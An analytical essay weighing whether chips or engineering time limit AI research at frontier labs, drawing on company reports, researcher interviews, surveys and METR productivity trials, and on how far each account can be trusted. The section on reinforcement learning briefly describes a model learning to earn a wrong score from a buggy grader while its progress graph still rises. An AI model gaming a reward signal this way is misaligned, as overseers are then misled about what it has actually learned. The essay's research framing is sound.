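Neither company names chips as the main limit on research today in its report. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic writes that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that the supply of chips and energy might come to limit progress. It expects that if AI systems could do all the research themselves, the pace would depend entirely on compute and on how fast they found ways to use it more efficiently. Both reports are milder than Brockman's complaints about compute the same year, but OpenAI wrote its report to show how much its agents were helping, so it had less reason than he did to stress a chip shortage.

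Better code can also get more work out of the same chips. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a gain in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers have already optimised the company's real training code. Still, even a 10% gain there would be like having 10% more chips.

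The agents also use compute. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. The company has not published how much of its research compute they use. It did report that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and 12% of the compute for research done by AI. Those are low estimates, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

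### Whether progress has sped up

Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. In September, Anthropic similarly reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The finding appeared in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on the model's abilities and risks published with its release.

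A fourfold gain in people's output is compatible with that finding. If experiments run one after another and take as long as before, the gain doubles the speed of research only if people's work used to take at least two thirds of the total time. So either people's work took a smaller share at Anthropic, or staff overestimated their gain, or the extra research had not yet affected the models.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a broader case for scepticism that September. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but questions whether the loop can sustain itself, with each generation of AI building a better successor faster than the last one did. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that, though he adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too.

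Part of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's chart of how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam takes the data to mean that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that each further improvement takes more research, compute and money than the last, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Theo Jaffee said of the same data that agents could not fully automate even the smaller tasks.

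OpenAI interprets the data more hopefully, since success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. Both readings can be right, because agents can get better at short tasks every month and still be far from doing a whole project alone. But the length of task an agent can finish alone is a poor measure of how much time it saves. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task has not automated it, but may still have saved the researcher most of the day. Naam's chart is therefore better evidence against research running without people than against each person getting much more done.

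Noahpinion sets METR's November assessment of Anthropic against these arguments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models that began in late 2025. This removes one explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research, but more compute for experiments could still be a cause. A company can give its researchers many more chips to test ideas on without increasing training compute any faster, and Tadepalli thinks research and development compute explains much of the acceleration. METR also used Anthropic's internal index of model ability, not the public one, so Naam could have been right that the public data showed nothing unusual in September.

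Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reply, which Noahpinion also quotes. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI recently became very good at, because both reward great persistence in working through many easy gains. The comparison is weakest on compute. Checking a finished proof takes a computer fairly little compute, but to find out whether a new training method works, a laboratory has to train a model with it, sometimes a large one.

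Several prominent forecasters quickly brought their dates forward after METR's assessment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He complained that they should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025, according to *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* by Woodhouse, who campaigns on the risks. This is less of a reversal since September than it seems, because the range around METR's estimate of 1.9 times includes both a clear doubling and much smaller increases.

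Anthropic's figures, taken at face value, allow a rough estimate of what share of research time people's work took up before the latest models. Staff estimated that AI made them 1.5 times as productive in 2025 and 12 times as productive in October 2026, so their output rose eightfold in between. If research sped up 1.9 times as a result, and experiments took as long as before, people's work must have taken up about 54% of the time in 2025. The share falls to 48% if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR thinks, and to about 35% if AI caused half of it, slightly more than Tadepalli allows.

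The estimate rises if staff overrate their gain. If their output rose only fourfold, people's work must have taken up 63% of the time to produce the same acceleration. All these figures treat growth in benchmark scores as the speed of research, which is a large assumption, and people's work includes choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as coding. Still, the figures suggest that both engineering time and chips limited research. An eightfold gain would have sped up research far more than 1.9 times if engineering time had been nearly the only limit, and hardly at all if chips had been.

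A direct measure of results would make such estimates less necessary. In November 2026, OpenAI published the improvement in its pre-training perplexity over time and proposed that laboratories use this measure to track the pace of progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But it also falls when a company trains a larger model, so outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each run to tell whether an improvement came from better research or more chips.

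## How the answers differ by seniority, team and access to compute

A company-wide average can hide large differences between roles. One engineer may wait a week for chips while a colleague never waits, and their director may not have launched a compute job in years. Few studies compare such people directly, so the evidence for several of these differences comes from a handful of researchers.

### Managers and the people who write the code

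Researchers spend less of their day on engineering as they become more senior, which Owen's more senior participants said happened as they moved into managing others. One participant said that people in AI who do no engineering are "almost always directly managing people who are doing the engineering". In planning, senior advisers more often set the direction and juniors turned it into experiments.

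Two people on the same project may therefore notice different shortages. When a junior researcher loses an afternoon to a bug, her manager may notice only that the project is late. But the manager sees more of the chip shortage, because whoever divides the chips hears from every team that wants more, while the researcher knows only how long her own job has waited. Mark Chen helps rank about 300 projects at OpenAI and has to turn some of them down, so he must be well aware that chips are scarce. This suggests that leaders would name compute more often than the people who write the code.

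Researchers' public statements are too few to show whether leaders name compute more often than less senior people do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has repeatedly named compute, and Anthropic's head of pre-training probably has too. But Noam Shazeer said Google had plenty of compute when he was co-leading Gemini, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs his own company, stressed ideas. Less senior researchers also disagree. In the same podcast episode, Sholto Douglas named compute and Trenton Bricken named engineers. One anonymous researcher told Forethought's interviewers that experiments were already waiting for chips, and another told Field that human time was a key constraint. The statements are also hard to compare because these people worked at different companies and answered different questions in different years.

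Seniority may matter less than whether a person allocates compute or has to ask for it. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, but he had to ask other executives for chips, and he complained about compute as any researcher might after being refused it.

Owen's interviews don't settle the matter either. Six participants mainly did research or engineering and two mainly managed, but Owen does not say which of them raised compute as an obstacle. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), a larger survey, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 for their job titles and how much unlimited compute would speed up progress. It compared students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives and founders and found at most weak differences in when each group expected AI to automate human work, but it did not publish the same comparison for the compute question.

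Coding agents may also be shrinking the difference between junior and senior work. The Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months presumably spent much of that time assigning tasks and checking results, as a manager would. If junior researchers work this way, they may start to report the same limits as their managers, even if chips are no scarcer than before.

### Small experiments and large ones

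The size of the experiment makes a clearer difference. Owen found that running experiments is a burden mainly for people who work on large ones. The participant who kept a spreadsheet of training jobs also had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Another prepared and launched batches of experiments, then tried to make sure that cluster faults didn't stop any of them. This person said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention.

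Large runs need more attention partly because they use more machines. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 days on average. A one-day run on a single machine will almost always finish, but a run on 1,000 machines, even with the same code, will have about one failure a day, and one failure may stop the whole run.

Forethought's interviewees said that coding time typically limits small experiments, while they expected chips to limit large ones. In an invented example, a researcher has an average of 100 chips and takes three days to write the code for any experiment. A small run uses 8 chips for two hours, so her chips could complete 150 such runs a day, far more than she could write. A large run uses 1,000 chips for ten days, which is as much compute as she gets in 100 days. Coding five times faster would save her 2.4 days on either experiment. That is more than three quarters of the time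 the small experiment takes, but about 2% of the time she needs to code the large one and save up the compute for it.

Forethought's interviewees said that large experiments lose little time to bugs because researchers often run them at a smaller scale first. A large run that goes smoothly may have taken weeks of debugging on smaller versions. People working on the same research could therefore disagree about what limits it, with those who launch the large run pointing to compute and those who prepared it pointing to engineering time.

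One person can also be short of both compute and engineering time. Owen's participant with the spreadsheet had also spent at least a month implementing variants of attention, and thought an agent that could run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. When discussing what AI might speed up, this participant said coding was "taking up all the time from people", while organising the training jobs took up only "some part" of it.

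### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and robotics

What limits the work also depends on the kind of research. One Forethought interviewee said fine-tuning uses quite a small fraction of a company's compute, and thought talent limited it more. Someone still has to decide what each specialised model should do, find suitable examples and judge the result, and a smaller run doesn't reduce that work. In pre-training, by contrast, a few people can use a huge number of chips for weeks.

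But "talent" is broader than engineering time. If a company lacks people who can tell a good fine-tuned model from a bad one, faster coding won't help it much. The remark also dates from March 2024, and post-training at the largest companies now includes reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

Forethought's interviewees said that reinforcement learning experiments typically have more coding errors than others, so this area would gain more than most if bugs disappeared. The errors are probably more common because they can go unnoticed in more places. In pre-training, researchers mostly prepare the data before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data by attempting tasks, another program scores the attempts, and training on those scores changes how the model attempts the next tasks. If the scoring program has a mistake, the run can continue without crashing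 while the model learns to earn the wrong score, and the graph of its progress still rises as it would in a correct run.

Finding such a mistake takes engineering time, because somebody has to read the model's attempts and notice they are wrong. The mistake also wastes chip time, because the team has to repeat the run. The engineer will remember spending two days debugging, while the next team in the queue will remember waiting two extra days for chips.

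This may be another reason Douglas talked about compute when he worked on Gemini and about a shortage of people once he worked on reinforcement learning.

In some fields, the main limit is something other than compute or engineering time. A Forethought interviewee said that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics. If a robot has to pick up a cup 10,000 times to produce that data, writing its software faster doesn't shorten the time those attempts take.

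### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) used 25 interviews to compare, by employer, how clear researchers thought the path to automated AI research was. The interviews don't allow the same comparison on compute. Most current company researchers thought the path was fairly clear and that gradual improvements would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Former company researchers had mixed views.

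Participants offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen for themselves how fast models improved and how often earlier objections turned out to be false. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, where anyone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Some participants said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies. The more sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

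The comparison is also rough. Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into categories, and the groups were small enough that two or three people's answers could change the result.

This doesn't show whether company researchers worry more or less about compute, because someone who thinks the path is clear may still think it requires an enormous number of chips. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, and another, already mentioned, named human time as the limit.

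In 10 interviews, compute came up when participants discussed whether companies would release AI systems that could do AI research. They pointed out that chips serving customers are not available for research. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would give a company good reason to keep such a system for itself. The estimate covers only the chips that run the AI system, and its experiments would need chips as well. Field and colleagues do not break down these 10 interviews by employer.

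### Three surveys of the wider field

Three surveys of AI researchers in general, including the one by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, reached many more people than the interviews did. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of researchers in the United States for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. All three surveys took place before coding agents became common, so they are best read as evidence about that earlier period.

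| Survey and year of answers | Respondents | Change to imagine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 complete responses | Unlimited compute for every researcher | 51.2% expected progress to speed up by 100% or more |
| Gelles and colleagues, 2022 | 410 complete and 123 partial responses | Twice the budget for their current or latest project | 52% would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy compute |
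| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey, though most questions went to only some of them | Half as much of each of five inputs over the past decade | A smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most |

The 2018 result is weaker support for compute as the bottleneck than it sounds, because a 100% speed-up is only a doubling. In the invented ten-day cycle, unlimited chips would remove the time spent waiting and running experiments. The researcher who spends 4 days on these would go 1.67 times as fast, and her colleague who spends 8 days would go five times as fast. Anyone who spends half the cycle on them would double their pace. By that measure, the respondents were split almost evenly on whether waiting and running took up more or less than half of the time.

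The question also mixed different uses of compute, because unlimited chips would let researchers train far larger models as well as run more experiments. The same page of the questionnaire showed an OpenAI chart on which the compute used for leading AI systems doubled every three and a half months. This may well have encouraged respondents to think that compute mattered.

In the 2022 survey, 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project of the past five years, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings do not show that talent was the bottleneck, since an input can be essential and still be plentiful. Respondents' plans for a doubled budget are better evidence, because they concern what respondents would add next. But the 52% who would hire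 first include both those who wanted researchers and those who wanted programmers or engineers, so the figure does not show how many were short of engineering time.

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. Researchers had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. The survey found no significant difference between how often they had revised projects for lack of researchers and for lack of compute, and 76% had revised a project for lack of compute at least sometimes. This pattern makes sense because a team that is short of chips can often train a smaller model, but a project is hard to scale down when the only person who knows how to do it is unavailable.

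In 2022, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next one. For better algorithms, the share was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next. Most respondents answered in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Respondents to the 2023 survey thought all five inputs had contributed substantially to AI progress: cheaper computing, researcher effort, better algorithms, funding and work on training data. They thought progress would have suffered most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Grace and colleagues stress that the estimates were fairly even across the inputs, which they take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They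 also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress.

The halvings may not have been equally severe, either. Suppose computing became 20 times cheaper over the decade. If its price had halved only half as many times, computing would have become only about 4.5 times cheaper, and the same money would have bought less than a quarter as many chips by the end. Respondents who imagined this were comparing half the researchers with less than a quarter of the chips, and would naturally expect the loss of chips to hurt more.

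Few respondents to any of these surveys can have worked at a frontier laboratory. In the 2022 survey, 120 of the 410 people who finished worked in industry, 84 of them at companies with more than 500 employees. Gelles and colleagues do not say how many of the 120 worked at frontier laboratories, some of which, such as Anthropic, were still small then. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for respondents' employers but did not report them. Grace and colleagues recruited people through their publications, which would miss company researchers who had published nothing in the previous year.

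### People with many chips and people with few

In the 2022 survey, researchers who had used more compute on their most demanding project were significantly more worried that a lack of it would hold back their future work. They had also more often changed their plans because they lacked compute. According to CSET's summary of the survey, they more often said they would spend extra money on compute first.

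Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers partly choose their own group. Someone who likes questions that need many chips will use many and want more, while someone with few chips can pick other questions. One respondent reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute would not block, and thought there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

This finding is probably the survey's most useful one for frontier laboratories. It suggests that their researchers, who are among the heaviest users of compute, would be more worried about chips than the average respondent was. How much more is hard to say. Few respondents had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours, so Gelles and colleagues put them all in one group when comparing levels of worry, and a laboratory with 50,000 GPUs uses that much in an hour.

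The same survey found surprisingly little difference between universities and companies. Academics reported spending less on compute, but they did not report using significantly fewer GPU-hours and were not significantly more worried about future access. But they were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. An hour on an old, slow GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so academics may still be using less computing power.

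Later evidence is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no strong correlation between compute and whether a team worked in academia or industry. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. It also notes that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. These findings can all be true if companies publish little about their largest experiments, because a study of published papers would then miss the work that uses the most chips.

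Chinese laboratories are a more direct comparison, because they build large models under American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to data efficiency. Better research could close both gaps, so on his account the chip shortage made good researchers more valuable.

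In the same interview, Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use chips from the training cluster without approval. So a company with far fewer chips than its rivals can still ration them less formally than OpenAI does. DeepSeek was small and had few customers at the time, which must have helped.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while his own team was stretched and needed most of its resources to meet delivery demands. A professor from China whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave a less sympathetic explanation for similar behaviour, calling Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. Delivery demands and a focus on applications would both leave fewer chips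 for experiments.

Liang compared chips with money, and Lin compared his company with OpenAI. Neither compared chips with engineering time. The rules on selling chips to China have also changed since Liang spoke. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell them in 2024. Lin spoke a month later, too soon for new deliveries to have helped much, and he has since left Qwen.

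## Reasons the accounts may mislead

Liang Wenfeng and Justin Lin led teams that would have benefited from more chips, so they had little reason to understate the shortage. A researcher with nothing to gain can also be wrong, because someone doing one job can't easily tell what limits the whole laboratory.

### Chips that cost the researcher nothing

Researchers at AI companies don't usually pay for the chips they use. A researcher therefore gains from running any experiment that might teach her something, even if the result is worth less than the chip time costs. She will want more chips long after the company has bought enough.

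Suppose a researcher has 20 experiments ready, each of which needs $50,000 of chip time. The best is worth $200,000 to the company, the next $190,000, and so on down to $10,000. The company should pay for the first 16, because the 17th is worth only $40,000. She would then have four left in the queue and could truthfully say that she is short of compute. If the company had paid for only eight, she would have 12 left and would say the same thing. But the next experiment is worth $40,000 in the first case and $120,000 in the second, and hardly anyone who complains about a queue mentions that value.

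Coding agents make complaints about scarce compute even harder to interpret. If agents let a researcher prepare 40 experiments instead of 20, her queue gets longer even if the extra 20 are all poor.

But free access to chips doesn't always create unlimited demand. In the 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, 82% of the academics used machines on their own premises, which were usually already paid for. Yet 43% of all respondents said they had not rejected any projects for lack of compute in the previous two years. Respondents also gave compute lower priority when they had to pay for it. Many had revised projects for lack of compute, but far fewer said it would be the first thing they bought if their budget doubled.

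A researcher doesn't pay for the chips she uses or the salaries of the infrastructure engineers who fix her jobs, so she has reason to ask for too much of both. Debugging takes up her own time, so her complaints about it are slightly better evidence of what limits her work than her requests for chips or engineers.

### The delay people notice

Someone who waits for chips every afternoon will remember the wait, whether or not it delays the company's work. Suppose a new model needs a training method that takes six weeks to develop and a dataset that takes ten weeks to collect, and both start at the same time. The team developing the method spends two of its six weeks waiting for chips. The team could correctly say that chips limit its work, but removing the wait would not finish the model any sooner, because the dataset would still take ten weeks.

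The wait matters more over a longer period, because without it the team could start its next method two weeks earlier. If every team reports the same wait, it is more likely to be slowing the company as well.

People can also notice a gain and miss the delay it causes elsewhere. O'Reilly reports figures from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests programmers' code changes. Across 28 million runs, activity was up 59%, but the median team's throughput on its main branch, the shared version of the code, was down 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A programmer on such a team would notice that she writes code much faster but might miss that the team finishes slightly less. These were ordinary software teams, though, and an AI laboratory may be less affected because much experimental code never has to join the main branch.

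### What speakers stand to gain

AI executives have to persuade investors to provide a great deal of money for chips. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which depends on managing investors' expectations. Greg Brockman made one of his strongest complaints about compute when an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had been right to commit so much to data centres.

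OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so they benefit when people believe that agents save engineers a lot of time. Both interests give the companies reason to say that coding is nearly solved and that AI research is held back by a shortage of chips. This may be true, but they would have the same reason to say it if it were only partly true.

A company president's claim that chips are scarce can be true even if he has an interest in making it. A company that really is short of chips has the strongest reason to raise money for them. Its president probably knows more about the shortage than anyone outside, but he would probably complain about a mild shortage too.

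Other speakers have different interests. Anthropic was recruiting engineers when it called engineering a major bottleneck in interpretability. Researchers may also overrate the importance of their own skills. CSET cautioned that its survey answers might reflect some self-interest and self-importance, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The respondents expected better algorithms to matter more than compute over the next decade, and many of them design algorithms for a living.

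Requests made inside a company are biased too. If managers assume every team exaggerates, a team that asks for exactly what it needs will get less than it needs. Ai2's researchers marked more and more jobs as high priority until only high-priority jobs ran. The labels were a poor indication of how much each job mattered, even though they weren't meant for investors.

### Missing numbers

Forethought's interviewers began by promising not to ask for specific details of anyone's work, and offered to show interviewees the report before publishing it. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotes, and removed details that might identify them. These precautions probably made people more candid, but they also made it harder to collect figures showing how much a shortage matters.

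One of Forethought's interviewees said that experiments were already waiting for compute, but the published account doesn't give the length of the wait. For a researcher who runs one ten-day experiment at a time, removing a one-day wait before each experiment would make her 1.1 times as fast, while removing a 20-day wait would make her three times as fast.

Companies publish some figures, such as OpenAI's account of how its GPUs moved between models in August 2026, but they choose which ones. METR, an outside investigator, saw evidence at Anthropic that the public has not seen, so readers who can't check the redacted parts can at least rely on a judgment other than the company's own.

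### Who agreed to talk

Forethought found its five interviewees through existing professional contacts. Even a random sample of five would be little evidence of how common a view is. If "most" of the five means four, the share of such researchers who would name compute could be from 28% to over 99% (95% confidence interval).

About one in seven of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. Of the 25 participants, the interviewers found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. People who write about self-improving AI have probably thought more about its ultimate limits, including chips, than colleagues who maintain data pipelines. However, Field and colleagues also asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

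Larger surveys may also be unrepresentative because of low response rates. Gelles and colleagues had email addresses for about 31,000 researchers and received 533 full or partial responses. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey of technical workers took part, while a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts did.

Low response rates could make compute look more important than it is, because researchers who are short of time may be more likely to refuse an hour-long interview than those who are waiting for their jobs to run. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

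Small samples can still show that a situation exists. One credible researcher's account of a backlog is enough to show that some laboratory had one in March 2024, but it takes many more accounts to show that this was normal.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Forethought's script includes a list of possible ways of "getting around the compute bottleneck". Interviewers read the list only to people who had already mentioned that bottleneck, so it can't have given them the idea, even though it looks like a leading question.

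The scenario is more likely to have influenced the answers, since it fixed the growth of compute in advance. When interviewers asked how much faster progress would be, they reminded people that compute was the same in both cases. They also asked whether there were any other bottlenecks, which invites people to find some, but asking whether abundant labour could get around each one invites people to play them down.

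The script may have affected a smaller finding too. If nobody suggested a task that could bring large gains without running into a bottleneck, the interviewer was to mention post-training, including fine-tuning. One interviewee said fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. The published account doesn't show whether the interviewee or the interviewer raised the subject.

Another interviewee was "glad to hear that people think" compute would be a bottleneck, because the alternative, runaway progress from better software alone, sounded "terrifying". The remark suggests that this person had heard what others had said, so the five answers may not have been independent. That would matter less if the person had already given estimates by then, but Forethought doesn't say when the remark came. Someone who fears runaway progress also has a reason to hope that compute will limit it,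 and may give arguments for that view too much weight.

The other two interview studies have milder versions of the problem. Field and colleagues asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and described it to those who had not. The description mentioned AI systems using "thousands of GPUs", so some participants heard about chips before they discussed constraints. Owen showed participants two engineering tasks for AI agents. Participants saw these in the second half of the interview, after they had described their own work, so the tasks don't explain why everyone called coding time-consuming.

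### How badly people judge their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

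Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The participants had reported the time for each task themselves, so their own figures contradicted their general impression. People may therefore be better at saying how long something took than how long it would have taken by another method. Outsiders' estimates were no more accurate. Machine learning experts, some from frontier AI companies, had predicted that AI would make the tasks 38% shorter, and economists had predicted 39%.

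The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps a researcher in late 2026. The tools were much weaker then, the programmers knew their projects very well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by Becker, time spent learning a tool may also bring benefits later, though he doubted that this explained the whole gap between the believed and measured effects of AI.

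In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant found it believable that AI had slowed the work down at the time, but much harder to believe only a few months later. The participant had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

This became a serious problem in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025. Its 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

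METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If she leaves out the tenth, the trial will show no saving. Time was also hard to measure in the follow-up, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement since early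 2025.

So neither trial gives a usable figure for current tools, but the first shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool makes them faster or slower. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's beliefs about their speed with measurements of it, so nobody knows whether the gap has shrunk as the tools have improved. The programmers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic staff who estimated a 12-fold gain did the same, their true gain would be about 8-fold, which is still very large, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor.

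METR's survey of technical workers gives some reason to think that people overstate how much AI increases the value of their work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about that value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and so answered more realistically, though they may have overcorrected.

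Researchers who overestimate how much time AI agents save them can also overestimate how much a shortage of chips limits their work. Suppose a researcher thinks an agent has cut her coding from four days to one, when it really takes three. If her project then runs two days later than she expects, she will look for a cause other than coding, and the wait for chips to run experiments is an obvious one.

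### Which accounts deserve more trust

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose half of all laboratories have a severe shortage of chips. Executives at 95% of those laboratories complain about compute, as do executives at 80% of the others, and the rest say chips are plentiful. Hearing a complaint then raises the probability of a severe shortage only from 50% to 54%, while hearing that chips are plentiful lowers it to 20%. By this test, Anthropic's most credible statements include its warning that its code counts overstate productivity and its report in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, because both make its product look less impressive. Noam Shazeer's remark that Google had plenty of compute also did not help him get more, though it made Google look strong.

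Accounts are more credible when named and anonymous sources agree, because the two have different reasons to distort the truth. Jan Leike wrote under his own name that the Superalignment team had struggled for compute, and about six anonymous people told Kahn much the same in more detail. Agreement is weaker evidence when the anonymous source might be someone who has also spoken publicly, and readers of the interview studies can't rule that out.

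General claims such as "We are compute bound" are harder to test than concrete descriptions because they give readers no details to check. One of Owen's participants described keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs, and readers can judge whether that chore reflected a shortage of chips or of people's time. Ai2's account of researchers holding GPUs with jobs that did nothing shows that Ai2's own rules caused part of the shortage.

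An account is also more credible when people act as it predicts. If researchers are short of chips, they should quickly find a use for any that become free, as researchers at OpenAI did in August 2026. If coding agents solve engineering problems, researchers should ask colleagues for less help, and at OpenAI they did. But behaviour shows what people want, which may not be what makes them faster. One programmer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People might use AI to avoid that feeling even if it saved them no time.

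The table ranks the kinds of account from most to least trustworthy by these tests. The order is a judgment, and a careful account of a lower-ranked kind can be more trustworthy than a careless one of a higher-ranked kind.

| Kind of account | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what staff did | OpenAI's GPUs moving between models | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | The company chose what to publish |
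| Detailed description of one system or project | Ai2's scheduler | Specific enough to question | May not be typical |
| Named and anonymous sources on the same events | The Superalignment team's compute | Speakers have different motives | People who leave may hold a grudge |
| Researchers' answers in long interviews | Douglas on ten times the chips for Gemini | The question is on record | Often an offhand guess |
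| Answers about an imagined company | Forethought's five interviewees | Everyone considers the same change | The scenario favours compute |
| Staff estimates of their own gain | Anthropic's figure of 12 times | Comes from the people doing the work | People can misjudge even the direction |
| Appeals for money or recruits | Brockman on data centres | The speaker may know the whole company | The speaker would probably say it anyway |

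Better questions could make some of these accounts stronger evidence. METR advises companies to ask managers or staff who study productivity about the gains, because they are closer to being experts on the subject than the people doing the work. It also suggests making hypothetical choices real. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, get the value the tools create. It would like to take the tools away from some respondents for a month in a future survey. A laboratory could do something similar by offering each team either more chips or another engineer at the same cost and recording which it chooses.

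## The accounts set beside economic estimates

A team's choice between more chips and another engineer would show which it values more today. It would not show how fast research would go if AI supplied ten or a thousand times as much labour and the supply of chips stayed the same. Economists who write about this use a formula first developed for factories:

pace = (a·L^ρ + (1−a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

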